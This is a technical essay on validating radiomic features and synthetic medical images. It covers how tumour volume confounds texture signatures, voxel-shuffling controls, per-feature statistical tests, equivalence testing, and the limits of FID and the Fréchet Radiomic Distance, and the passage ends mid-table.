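In 2014 Hugo Aerts and colleagues published a radiomic signature, a score combining a few image features, to predict how long cancer patients would survive. According to Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, the group reduced 440 features to four and fitted the score to CT scans of 422 patients with lung cancer. The four were energy, compactness, grey-level non-uniformity (a run-length feature), and grey-level non-uniformity computed on a wavelet-filtered copy of the scan. In three other groups of patients, the signature had a concordance index of 0.65 to 0.69. This index is the share of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by survival, so guessing would give 0.5. Later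 studies confirmed the signature on further datasets, and it became one of the best known in the field.

Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, fitted a model with these features and then tested it on scans in which they had shuffled all the voxels but left the tumour masks in place. For head and neck cancer, the concordance index was 0.64 with both the real and the shuffled scans. For lung cancer, the shuffled scans gave 0.60. Tumour volume alone gave 0.64.

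The definitions explain most of this. Energy is the sum of the squared intensities in the region, so for $N$ voxels it equals $N$ times the average squared intensity. Grey-level non-uniformity is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_i R_i^2 = R \sum_i q_i^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the number of runs at grey level $i$, $R$ is the total number of runs and $q_i = R_i/R$. If two tumours consist of the same tissue and one has eight times the volume, it has about eight times as many voxels and runs, so both features are about eight times as large. Shuffling breaks up the runs, but a larger tumour still has more of them.

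Putz and Fietkau report that three of the four features had rank correlations with tumour volume of 0.76 to 0.99, with the two non-uniformity features at 0.97 or above. Correcting the features for volume reduced both their correlations with volume and their predictive power. The fourth feature, compactness, describes shape. It correlated only weakly with volume and helped to predict survival even when the model already included volume.

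The way the original group chose its features probably contributed. The group looked for features that were stable across repeat scans and predictive of survival, and tumour volume is both. Comparing synthetic images using only the most repeatable features could likewise favour features that measure size.

Putz and Fietkau also think the criticism goes slightly too far. Aerts and colleagues had compared their signature with volume in 2014, and adding the signature to volume raised the concordance index from 0.63 to 0.65, from 0.68 to 0.69 and from 0.65 to 0.68 in the three groups. The gains were small but statistically significant. Welch and colleagues also used different software from Aerts and colleagues, and their head and neck data came from another study.

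A larger experiment gave a similar result. *An open-source foundation for head and neck radiomics* (Scott, Kim and colleagues, 2024) extracted 1,317 features from each of 2,988 tumours in 2,949 patients, then repeated the extraction on shuffled scans and on scans with every voxel replaced by a random value from the scan's range. Models built on published signatures performed about equally well on all three versions, and a model using volume alone did about as well. Random replacement is the more telling control because it also destroys the histogram of the whole scan, which shuffling keeps, so almost the only patient-specific information left is the tumour mask.

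Texture features can still be useful, because the dependence on size seems to affect only a minority of them, although a careless selection can concentrate those features in one signature. Bianchini, Santinha and colleagues (2020), in *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images*, scanned a test object whose inserts of plastic beads in gel imitate tumour texture. Of 944 features, only about 3% correlated strongly between the original and the shuffled images. Nineteen of these also correlated strongly with shape, and the researchers recommend excluding them from the start.

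Results from patients are mixed. *A Machine Learning Challenge for Prognostic Modelling in Head and Neck Cancer* (2021) reports that the predictions of two models built on hand-crafted features correlated strongly with tumour volume (0.79 and 0.85). The predictions of the best image-only entry had a correlation with volume of only 0.22, and they predicted survival better than volume did. *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) compared its models with others trained on the volume of the marked region and found that its models captured substantial information beyond volume.

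Suppose a developer generates synthetic tumours inside real masks and shows that a survival signature works as well on them as on the originals. If the signature depends on volume, the masks guarantee this result, and tumours filled with noise could pass the same test. The developer should therefore also report the result for shuffled tumours.

Free software makes such controls easy to run. ecosyste.ms' *READII*, a catalogue entry for one such package, lists three places to shuffle, and each preserves different information inside the tumour mask:

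| Voxels shuffled | Histogram inside the mask | Texture inside the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour only | Unchanged | Destroyed |
| Whole scan | Replaced by a random sample of the whole scan | Destroyed |
| Everything except the tumour | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The mask stays the same whether the tumour, its surroundings or the whole scan is shuffled. A feature that keeps its value when only the tumour is shuffled contains no information about texture. If it also keeps its value when the whole scan is shuffled, it probably reflects the mask. Shuffling only the surroundings is useful for models that use the image outside the mask, such as neural networks that receive the whole scan.

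bhklab's *Usage Guide* also describes a software option to crop each scan to a cube and resample it to a fixed size before extracting features. If the cube fits closely around the tumour, large and small tumours have similar numbers of voxels, which removes much of the effect of volume.

### Three meanings of "first-order"

A claim that synthetic images "match in first-order statistics" can mean three different things:

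| What "order" counts | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels that the formula considers together | Histogram features, such as variance | Co-occurrence features, such as contrast |
| The moment of a distribution | The mean | Variance and covariance |
| Features that the evaluator compares together | Each feature by itself | Pairs of features, for example their correlation |

In radiomics, "order" normally refers to the number of pixels considered together, so variance is a first-order feature, although statisticians call it a second moment. Deshpande and colleagues warn against this confusion in their 2021 work on testing generators with artificial images, where "order" refers to the arrangement of pixels.

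The meanings can also apply to the same statistic. An evaluator who averages co-occurrence contrast over 1,000 images gets the first moment of a second-order feature. Like any average, it can be right even when the individual images are wrong.

Laslo and colleagues compared brain MRI features one at a time, using a test that looks for any difference between two distributions. Their comparison is first-order in the last sense, although many of the features describe texture. It would detect a feature with the right average but the wrong spread, but it could miss errors in how features are combined. For example, if large tumours are coarse and small ones smooth in real patients, a generator could reverse this and still produce the correct distributions of size and coarseness.

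### What first-order features are good for

First-order features are quick to compute, easy to interpret and sensitive to several common faults. If a generator makes every pixel 50 HU too bright, the mean rises by 50 HU and the variance stays the same. If it exaggerates all differences in brightness by 10%, the standard deviation rises by 10%. Independent noise adds its variance to the image's, so if a patch of liver has a standard deviation of 10 HU and the generator adds noise with the same standard deviation, the total rises to about 14 HU.

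Some CT calibration checks do not need a reference set, because air in the windpipe should be close to −1000 HU in any patient. Raw MRI values have no such fixed reference value, but multiplying the whole image by a constant does not change the ratio between the mean intensities of two tissues, such as white and grey matter in the brain. With scans taken at the same settings, an evaluator can compare this ratio between real and synthetic images.

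The region measured affects how clearly the standard deviation shows noise and blur. Consider a CT image that is half air at −1000 HU and half soft tissue at 0 HU. Its standard deviation is 500.1 HU with noise of 10 HU and 500 HU without it, so a generator could remove all the noise and barely change the result. In a uniform patch of tissue, the same loss would reduce the standard deviation from 10 HU to 0. Blur also lowers the standard deviation in such a patch. Replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours cuts it to a third if the noise is independent between pixels. The reduction is smaller in real CT, where the noise in neighbouring pixels is partly correlated.

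It helps to run these checks before any texture comparison, because texture features depend on the histogram too. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the pixel values and $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbours, then in a large image

$$\text{contrast} \approx 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

Exaggerating brightness differences by 10% raises co-occurrence contrast by 21%, even if every pixel is in the right place. An evaluator who looked only at contrast might conclude that the generator made the texture too rough, when it had actually got the brightness scale wrong. With a fixed number of bins per region, the texture features would not show the error, and only the first-order check would reveal it.

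## Comparing radiomic features one at a time

In most radiomic comparisons, the evaluator computes each feature for every real and synthetic image, runs a statistical test on each feature separately, and reports the share that did not differ significantly. That share is easy to misread because it depends on the number of images and how the evaluator handles the tests, as well as on the generator.

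The choice of test depends on whether each synthetic image has a real counterpart. For example, a synthetic CT scan made from a patient's MRI may have a real CT scan of the same patient to match. If there are no counterparts, the evaluator can only compare how a feature is distributed across the real and synthetic sets.

### Unmatched sets

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is the most common choice for unmatched sets. For any value $x$, let $F_{\text{real}}(x)$ be the share of real images whose feature is at most $x$, and $F_{\text{syn}}(x)$ the same share for synthetic images. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

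$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{syn}}(x) \right|.$$

Suppose 70% of real tumours and 40% of synthetic ones have a contrast of at most 2.5, and the gap is no larger at any other value. Then $D$ is 0.3. $D$ also measures how well this feature alone can separate synthetic tumours from real ones. Calling every tumour above 2.5 synthetic and the rest real would be right for 70% of the real tumours and 60% of the synthetic ones. With equal numbers of each, that is 65% overall, and in general the best single cut-off classifies a fraction $(1+D)/2$ correctly.

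The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values have moved, which the test does not. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) explains how to calculate it. For a single feature and sets of equal size, the evaluator sorts both lists, pairs the values in order and averages the absolute differences. If the real values are 2, 4 and 9 and the synthetic ones 5, 3 and 10, each sorted pair differs by 1, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the real values makes distances comparable across features.

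If 5 of 100 synthetic tumours have a value ten standard deviations too high and the rest are correct, the gap $D$ is only about 0.05. This is far below 0.19, the level above which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is significant with 100 images in each group. The Wasserstein distance, however, is half a standard deviation, which is hard to overlook.

Levene's test, which compares variances, is useful for finding a lack of variety. It replaces each value with its distance from the average of its own set, then checks whether these distances are larger in one set than in the other. If a feature has a bell-shaped distribution and the synthetic images have the right average but half the real spread, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov $D$ is 0.16. With 50 images in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would usually miss this difference, while Levene's test would almost always detect it.

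### Matched images

For matched images, the usual measure is the concordance correlation coefficient, which also appears in test-retest studies. If a feature has mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$ in the real images, $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ in the synthetic ones, and an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of $\rho$ between the two, then

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_r\sigma_s}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_s^2 + (\mu_r - \mu_s)^2}.$$

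Hutson and Yu (2021), in *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient*, write the coefficient as the ordinary correlation $\rho$ multiplied by a second factor, which is 1 only if the means and standard deviations agree. The ordinary correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, but agreement requires them to lie on the line where the synthetic value equals the real one.

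Take three tumours with mean intensities of 20, 30 and 40 HU:

| Synthetic values | Fault | Ordinary correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 80, 90 HU | All 50 HU too bright | 1 | 0.05 |
| 25, 30, 35 HU | Differences between patients halved | 1 | 0.80 |

A paired t-test is not enough to show agreement, because it only checks whether the average difference is zero. It can miss large errors that cancel out across patients. A small difference in the means can also lead it to reject a method that agrees well, as *Myocardial blood flow quantification by Rb-82 cardiac PET/CT* points out in a comparison of two heart-scan programs.

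With few patients, a high concordance coefficient can arise by chance. Hutson and Yu ran simulations with 10 pairs of values and no real agreement. The standard test had a false-positive rate of 12% with normally distributed data and 20% with a heavier-tailed distribution, instead of the intended 5%. Their own test, which compares the coefficient with those from many random re-pairings of the values, had rates of about 5% and 6%, respectively.

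### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "the same"

A significance test asks whether the data would be surprising if the two sets came from the same distribution. With few images, even a large difference is not surprising. For $n$ images a side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level needs a gap of about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$. If a feature is bell-shaped and the generator shifts every value by the same amount, the gaps correspond to these shifts:

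| Images a side | Gap needed | Shift that produces this gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.7 standard deviations |
| 500 | 0.086 | 0.22 standard deviations |
| 5,000 | 0.027 | 0.07 standard deviations |

With 50 real and 50 synthetic images, a shift of 0.7 standard deviations can pass the test, while with 5,000 of each, a shift of 0.07 can fail. These limits are approximate because sampling noise moves the observed gap up or down. If real tumours have an average contrast of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the small study could miss an error of 14 in the average, and the large one could reject the generator over an error of 1.4. An evaluator could therefore make a generator more likely to pass by using fewer images.

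The share of features that do not differ significantly between real and synthetic images is the usual headline figure, but it can hide a lot, as a study of synthetic lung nodules shows. *Generation of synthetic ground glass nodules using generative adversarial networks (GANs)* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a GAN trained on 340 real nodules from 216 patients. It draws ground-glass nodules, hazy spots that may be cancerous, into blanked-out patches of real CT slices. The researchers compared about 50 real and 50 synthetic nodules, and 58 of 93 features (62%) did not differ significantly in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They took this as proof that the GAN was learning detailed features of real nodules.

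The individual results are more informative than the total. The test found no clear error in the mean or variance of the pixel values, but the median failed with a p-value of 0.0004, and skewness and kurtosis failed with p-values below one in a million, so the shape of the histogram was wrong. Energy, run-length non-uniformity and two versions of grey-level non-uniformity also had p-values below one in a million. All four grow with the size of the marked region, so the synthetic nodules may have been the wrong size. Comparing shape features would have shown whether they were, but the researchers did not do this.

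The total also counts some measurements twice. Two of the passing features, joint average and sum average, have identical p-values because one is double the other. Among the failing features, total energy is energy multiplied by voxel volume.

With 93 tests at the 5% level, about five features would differ significantly by chance even if the generator were perfect. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Wang and colleagues did not apply it. Doing so would have left only 17 significant differences and raised the share of features without one from 62% to 82%, although the nodules would be the same. Because the correction guards against false claims of a difference, it makes success easier for an evaluator who hopes to find none. With 93 features and 50 images in each group, a feature could be off by one standard deviation and still show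 no significant difference after the correction.

### Testing for agreement

An equivalence test makes the evaluator show that any difference is small. Before looking at the synthetic images, the evaluator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable difference. The synthetic set passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. By convention this is a 90% interval, which gives a 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence.

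Take the feature with a real average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and suppose the margin is 4 in either direction. If the synthetic average is 102, the result depends on the number of images as follows:

| Images a side | 90% interval for the difference | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −4.6 to 8.6 | No significant difference | Not shown to be equivalent |
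| 1,000 | 0.5 to 3.5 | Significant difference | Equivalent |

The two tests give opposite results in both rows. The equivalence test is more useful here because a good generator is more likely to pass with more data, and a small sample does not by itself produce a pass.

The real-to-real baseline is the natural source for the margin, preferably measured between two real collections that would both be acceptable for the intended use, such as scans from two hospitals whose data a developer would be willing to combine. Randomly dividing one hospital's patients is not enough, because the margin would shrink as the sets grow, which brings back the problem with significance tests. The averages of two random groups of 50 typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations, and those of two groups of 5,000 by about 0.02. If a feature feeds into a known calculation, the margin can instead be the largest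 error that would leave the result essentially unchanged.

For matched images, Hutson and Yu's test can serve the same purpose. It checks whether the concordance coefficient exceeds a chosen value, such as the coefficient between repeat scans of real patients.

For any test, the evaluator should report the size of each difference, in standard deviations of the real images' values, with its confidence interval, so that readers can apply a stricter or looser standard. The evaluator should also choose one feature in advance to represent each group of near-duplicates. A claim that every feature on the list is equivalent needs no correction for multiple tests, because a single failure defeats it. If the evaluator instead tests hundreds of features and reports only the ones that passed, some of them may have passed by chance.

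The unit of analysis should be the patient. Laslo and colleagues, whose diffusion model enlarges brain tumours in images, had about 7,600 test slices with tumours from only about 150 patients. If the slices were independent, a gap of 0.022 between two groups of 7,600 would be significant at the 5% level. With 150 in each group, the gap would have to be 0.16. Because neighbouring slices of one brain are so similar, 0.16 is closer to the correct threshold. The evaluator can average each feature over a patient's slices, or compute the confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole patients.

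In other respects their analysis was more careful than most. They applied the Bonferroni correction, compared two sets of real scans, and passed real slices through the model without asking for any tumour growth. Almost as many features changed in that control as with growth, which suggests that much of the change comes from the model's processing rather than from larger tumours. Comparing each processed slice with its known original would have been a stronger test, because if the model made half the slices rougher and half smoother, the overall distribution could stay nearly the same.

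Their summary reports that 83% of features did not differ significantly, but this is a share of only the features that had not differed between the two real sets. Among all of the roughly 200 features tested, it would be about 64%. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the size of the differences.

### Features that agree because the outline does

Matched images can mislead in a different way. *Comprehensive evaluation of similarity between synthetic and real CT images* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied 127 patients with nasopharyngeal cancer, which grows behind the nose. Each patient had an MRI and a CT scan on the same day in the same position. The researchers trained two models to turn the MRI into a CT scan: a U-Net, which learned from matched pairs of scans, and a CycleGAN, which does not need matched pairs. In the 27 test patients, they compared 837 features of the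 real and synthetic CT scans for the tumour and five healthy structures (the brainstem, two salivary glands and two lobes of the brain).

| | U-Net | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Average pixel error in the tumour | 115 HU | 149 HU |
| Tumour features with a concordance of at least 0.75 | 23% | 37% |
| Average pixel error in the healthy structures | 6 to 29 HU | 38 to 52 HU |
| Features of the healthy structures with a concordance of at least 0.75 | 11% | 9% |

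Few features agreed well between the synthetic and real images, and a small pixel error did not guarantee agreement. The U-Net had the smaller pixel error in the tumour, but fewer of its tumour features agreed. One possible reason is that a U-Net trained to minimise pixel error tends to produce an average of the plausible images, which blurs texture.

Both models also did better on tumour features than on healthy tissue, which looks odd because their pixel errors were much smaller in healthy tissue. The reason is probably that concordance can be low simply because patients barely differ. Brainstems look much alike on CT, whereas the tumours varied widely in their mix of soft tissue, bone and air. The low scores for healthy structures therefore don't prove that the models reproduced them badly.

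The features that did agree may also be weak evidence about the models, because some of them depend on region size. In every region, the features with a concordance of at least 0.9 included coarseness and four kinds of non-uniformity. Shafiq-ul-Hassan, Latifi and colleagues (2018), in *Voxel size and gray level normalization of CT radiomic features*, examined ten features suspected of depending on region size, in 18 lung tumours of 4 to 123 cm³. Eight had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the number of voxels in the tumour. They describe coarseness, grey-level non-uniformity and run-length non-uniformity, among others, as size-dependent. Yuan and colleagues used the same outline on both scans of each patient, so the region sizes matched exactly. They left out shape features for this reason, but size-dependent texture features have the same problem.

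This could account for most of the best results outside the tumour. Each of the five features has nine versions, one from the original image and one from each of eight wavelet-filtered copies. If all nine versions of each feature follow region size, then 45 of the 837 features, or 5.4%, do so. In the healthy structures, 5.4% of features had a concordance of at least 0.9 for the U-Net and 5.2% for the CycleGAN. The match may be a coincidence, since Yuan and colleagues also found that wavelet features capturing fine detail tended to agree less well.

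Only a minority of features depend this strongly on size. In *CT radiomics showed no improvement beyond volume dynamics*, a study of metastatic melanoma, 19 of 288 features had a correlation above 0.7 with lesion volume. In *Stability of radiomics features in apparent diffusion coefficient maps*, 73 of 1,322 had a correlation above 0.8. But those few features tend to rank highest for agreement. Van Timmeren and colleagues found that features were generally more repeatable the more closely they followed tumour volume. An evaluator can check for this by filling the outline of each real tumour with random values, drawn from the same range for every patient, and computing each feature's rank correlation with its values in the original images. The random values contain no information about the patient, so a strong correlation must come from the outline.

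Yuan and colleagues concluded that current models cannot effectively learn radiomic features. They may be right, but they did not compare repeat CT scans of their patients, which would have shown how much agreement was possible. In the study of diffusion maps, a type of MRI, only 25% to 32% of features reached a concordance of 0.85 when researchers rescanned real patients within a week. Agreement on the features a user needs also matters more than the overall percentage. Of 21 features that earlier studies of nasopharyngeal cancer had found important, 10 reached 0.75 with the U-Net and 9 with the CycleGAN.

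### Features that match separately but not together

A generator can reproduce the distribution of each feature correctly while reversing the relationship between tumour size and coarseness. For example, the correlation between the two might be 0.8 in real patients and −0.8 in the synthetic images. Such a generator would pass every test described so far for unmatched sets, however many images the evaluator used.

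One way to look for such errors is to compute the correlation between every pair of features in each set and compare the two tables. Giardina and Vilaplana (2026) did this in *3D-StyleGAN2-ADA*, a study of synthetic prostate MRI. They compared a reference set of 750 real scans with 750 other real scans and with 750 synthetic scans from each of two GANs. One GAN worked from noise alone and the other also received a label for significant cancer. They started with 130 features and kept 23 after removing redundant and unstable ones.

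In the synthetic images, entropy, elongation and several texture features differed from the reference about as much as they did in the second real set. Prostate volume and surface area differed considerably more, in both their spread and the shape of their distributions. The researchers suggest that the GANs may have produced too narrow a range of prostates. But the outlines of the real prostates came with the dataset, while a segmentation program outlined the synthetic ones, and this difference could also have shifted the volumes.

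The measures that combine features looked better:

| Compared with the reference set | Mahalanobis distance | p-value of Hotelling's test | Difference between correlation tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second real set | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Synthetic, from noise alone | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Synthetic, with cancer label | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

On the first two measures, the synthetic sets were closer to the reference than real scans were. But the Mahalanobis distance here measures the distance between the averages of two sets, adjusted for the spread and correlation of the features, and Hotelling's test checks whether that distance is significant. Neither would detect that a set had the right averages but too little variety. The GANs had also trained on nearly all of the scans that the reference set was drawn from, so a close match in the averages is less impressive.

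The last column measures the relationships between features. On this measure, the synthetic sets were about twice as far from the reference as the second real set was. Giardina and Vilaplana call this deviation mild and the overall agreement comparable to that between real sets. With only one pair of real sets, we can't tell how much the baseline of 0.39 would vary, but a twofold difference suggests that the agreement is weaker than they describe. The Fréchet Radiomic Distance also accounts for relationships between features, because it uses covariances.

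Correlations describe only straight-line relationships between pairs of features, but a classifier can also detect more complex patterns. The evaluator labels each image's list of features as real or synthetic, trains a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using some of the patients, and tests it on the others. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes how to use such tests to judge generative models. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, an accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference, and 100% means it separated the two sets completely.

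In the example with the reversed correlation, if both features have bell-shaped distributions, the best possible classifier reaches 80% accuracy. It classifies a tumour as real if its size and coarseness are both above average or both below, and as synthetic otherwise. But logistic regression, which adds up the features with fixed weights, would stay near 50% even with unlimited data, because both features have the same average in the two sets. Bischoff and colleagues likewise show that the test can miss a real difference if the neural network is poorly chosen or the sample is too small, so an accuracy near 50% doesn't by itself show that the two sets match.

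The classifier in the lung nodule study seems to have been weak. Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the radiomic features of their 100 nodules, and it sorted 62% correctly, compared with 74% for the clinicians. Yet if the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests used the same nodules, a p-value below one in a million means $D$ was above 0.5 for both kurtosis and skewness. A single cut-off on either feature would then have sorted more than 75% correctly. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the cut-off is chosen on the same nodules, but a good classifier should still have done better than 62%. The logistic regression had 93 features and only 75 nodules to learn from in each round, so it probably fitted chance patterns.

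A classifier can also work directly on the pixels and use information that no radiomic feature captures. Laslo and colleagues trained one that distinguished real from generated brain slices with 69% accuracy, although they reported that most features agreed. This result does not show whether the difference matters, because a classifier may respond to a harmless trace of image processing. It might also separate real scans from two hospitals, so training the same classifier on two real sets provides a baseline for judging its accuracy.

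A classifier accuracy close to 50% also does not rule out serious faults in a few images. If 5% of synthetic images are grossly wrong and the rest are perfect, the best possible accuracy is 52.5%, and distinguishing this reliably from guessing would take about 1,600 test images. In a particle physics study, *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023), a classifier could barely tell simulated collisions from generated ones, and the researchers attributed its small success to rare events that the generator had modelled poorly. In medical images the rare cases may be the important ones, so the evaluator should look at the synthetic images that the classifier most confidently identified as synthetic.

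## Reducing the comparison to a single distance

Testing hundreds of features separately gives hundreds of results and can miss errors in how the features combine. Studies of generators therefore usually report one distance between the real and synthetic sets. This makes generators easy to rank, but two sets can have a distance of zero and still differ in ways that matter to a patient.

### The Fréchet distance

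Take one feature and pair every real image with a synthetic one. The smallest average squared difference that any pairing can achieve is a natural measure of how far apart the two sets are. Let $X$ be the real value in a pair and $Y$ the synthetic one, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ and standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_s$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = (\mu_r-\mu_s)^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_s^2 - 2\,\text{cov}(X,Y).$$

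Only the covariance depends on the pairing, and it cannot exceed $\sigma_r\sigma_s$. The average is therefore at least

$$d^2 = (\mu_r-\mu_s)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_s)^2,$$

and $d$ is the Fréchet distance. If the feature is normally distributed (bell-shaped) in both sets, pairing the values in order reaches this minimum. For other distributions the true minimum may be higher, so the formula can understate the distance but never overstate it.

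With many features, each set has a list of means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. The formula becomes

$$d^2 = \|\mu_r-\mu_s\|^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_s-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right),$$

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. If the features are uncorrelated, this is the one-feature formula added up over all the features.

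Because the distance includes the covariances, it can detect the reversed relationship between tumour size and coarseness, where the correlations are 0.8 and −0.8. If each feature has a variance of 1 and the means are equal, the second term is 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, so $d$ is about 1.26.

### Faults that barely change the distance

Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution in real images but is always +1 or −1 in synthetic ones, equally often. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the Fréchet distance is zero. A generator that drew only small and large tumours could get this perfect score. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would easily detect the difference, because the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions is 0.34.

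Rare errors also have little effect. Suppose 98% of synthetic images are correct and the other 2% are wrong by 3 standard deviations in one feature. The mean shifts by 0.06 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.085, so

$$d = \sqrt{0.06^2 + 0.085^2} \approx 0.10.$$

If every image were off by a harmless 0.10 standard deviations, the distance would be the same.

Chance differences can hide a distance this small. If two sets of $n$ images come from the same source and have 464 features, each with a variance of 1, random differences in the means alone add about $928/n$ to $d^2$. With 5,000 images in each set, that gives a distance of about 0.43, four times the effect of the faulty images.

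### How FID works

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) gets its features from Inception v3, an encoder, which is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Inception v3 was trained to sort 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 everyday classes. The software resizes each image to fit the network and takes the 2,048 numbers from the layer just before the final classification. It then computes the means and covariances of these features for each set of images and applies the formula. FID is the squared distance, $d^2$. It does not rescale the features, so those that vary most have the most influence.

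A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and errors in estimating them tend to raise FID. Konz and colleagues estimate that a stable FID requires 10,000 to 100,000 images, far more than most medical datasets contain.

### How FRD works

The Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD), which Konz and colleagues published in *Medical Image Analysis* in January 2026, replaces the encoder with radiomic formulas. Their experiments used two-dimensional slices of 256 by 256 pixels. PyRadiomics computes first-order and texture features from each whole slice and from wavelet-filtered copies of it, 464 in total.

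*FRD (Fréchet Radiomic Distance)*, a software guide by Konz, Osuala and colleagues, lists neither shape features nor dependence features in the current version. Dependence features are one way to tell the plaid texture from static. The guide also lists settings for standardising each image's intensities before extraction, a step that hides errors in overall brightness.

Next, the software subtracts each feature's mean in the reference set and divides by its standard deviation there. It then computes the Fréchet distance and takes the logarithm. The published descriptions of these last steps do not agree:

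| Description | Features scaled to | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Reference set | log $d$ |
| Software default | Reference set | log $d^2$ |
| Project page | Both sets together | $d^2$ |

The software default is exactly twice the value in the paper's formula. The project page, *Fréchet Radiomic Distance* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2026), lists 0 as the score for identical sets, but on a logarithmic scale a score of 0 means a distance of 1, and identical sets would score minus infinity.

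The choice of scaling matters even more. Suppose a synthetic feature is shifted by 10 standard deviations of the real images but has the right spread. The shift adds 100 to $d^2$ if the feature is scaled to the real images alone, but less than 4 if it is scaled to both sets together, because the shift inflates the combined standard deviation.

Some published FRD values are hard to reconcile with the formula. Konz and colleagues report 71.3 for an early version of a generator of abdominal CT slices. If this is the natural logarithm of $d$, the distance is about $10^{31}$ standard deviations. If it is the logarithm of $d^2$, the distance is still about $3 \times 10^{15}$. Both distances are too large to plausibly reflect differences in anatomy or texture.

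One possible explanation is a feature that is constant in the reference set except for rounding errors. If its standard deviation is $10^{-16}$, an error of 0.3 in the synthetic images gives a log $d^2$ of about 71. That feature would then determine the score, and even large errors in the other 463 would barely change it. An evaluator can avoid this by removing features that are nearly constant in the reference set and checking which of the remaining features contribute most to the distance.

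This might also help explain why FRD is so stable with few images. Konz and colleagues found that it changed little even with only 10 images, while FID drifted, and they attribute FRD's stability to a few features dominating the calculation. That stability is less useful if the dominant features are unrelated to the fault in question.

### The evidence for FRD

To test whether FRD predicts usefulness, Konz and colleagues trained six translation models on each of four pairs of image types, such as spine MRI and CT. They took programs trained on real images, ran them on the translated images, and correlated the programs' performance with each distance. For a good distance, performance should fall as the distance increases, so the correlation should be strongly negative.

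| Distance | Average correlation, all tasks | Segmentation only, without abdominal scans |
|---|---|---|
| FRD | −0.43 | −0.58 |
| RadFID | −0.36 | −0.70 |
| FID | −0.17 | −0.34 |

RadFID is FID with an encoder trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. FRD did best overall, but RadFID did better for segmentation when the researchers left out the abdominal scans, where correlations were low. Each correlation for a single task is based on only six models, so it would have to be stronger than about −0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

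The spine results show most clearly how FID can fail. The translation model with the best FID, 197, produced images that had visibly lost bone structure. A segmentation program run on those images had a Dice score of only 0.10, where 0 means no overlap between two outlines and 1 means a perfect match. The model with the highest Dice score, 0.28, had the second-worst FID. FRD and RadFID both gave the damaged images poor scores. Even the best translation was far from faithful, since the same program scored 0.95 on real scans.

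Radiomic features were less consistent at detecting images from the wrong domain, such as another scanner or type of MRI. To test this, Konz and colleagues measured how far each image's features lay from the reference average. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image from the wrong domain lies farther from that average than one from the right domain. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

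| Images | FRD's features | FID's features |
|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, different scanners | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Brain MRI, different scan types | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Spine, MRI and CT | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Abdomen, MRI and CT | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The perfect result on breast MRI is impressive because the two scanners' images look very similar. On brain MRI, however, FID's features did better. The paper also reports that, at a fixed threshold on brain MRI, radiomic features detected 95% of wrong-domain images and correctly accepted 92% of the others, with an overall accuracy of 57%. One of these figures must be wrong, because accuracy has to lie between the other two. The 95% is probably the mistake, because it would also require an AUC of at least 0.87.

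FRD's agreement with expert readers is promising but uncertain. Two breast radiologists and a surgical oncologist rated the realism of 90 synthetic mammograms, and FRD had a correlation of about −0.65 with their ratings. FID and RadFID had positive correlations, the wrong direction. But the correlations were calculated from averages for six groups of images (three datasets, two views each). With six points, a correlation as strong as FRD's would appear by chance about one time in six. When the researchers corrected for how the readers rated real mammograms, an earlier version of FRD did somewhat better than the current one.

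### Which images should train the encoder?

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues found evidence against the intuitive view that an encoder for medical images should be trained on medical images. They trained 16 GANs, using four datasets and four ways of augmenting the training images. For each GAN, five specialists tried to tell ten real images from ten synthetic ones. The researchers compared the results with Fréchet distances from seven encoders trained on photographs and four trained on RadImageNet.

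The two kinds of encoder disagreed sharply on liver CT:

| Augmentation method | Synthetic images taken for real | Distance, photograph-trained Inception | Distance, radiology-trained Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.48 | 3.67 |
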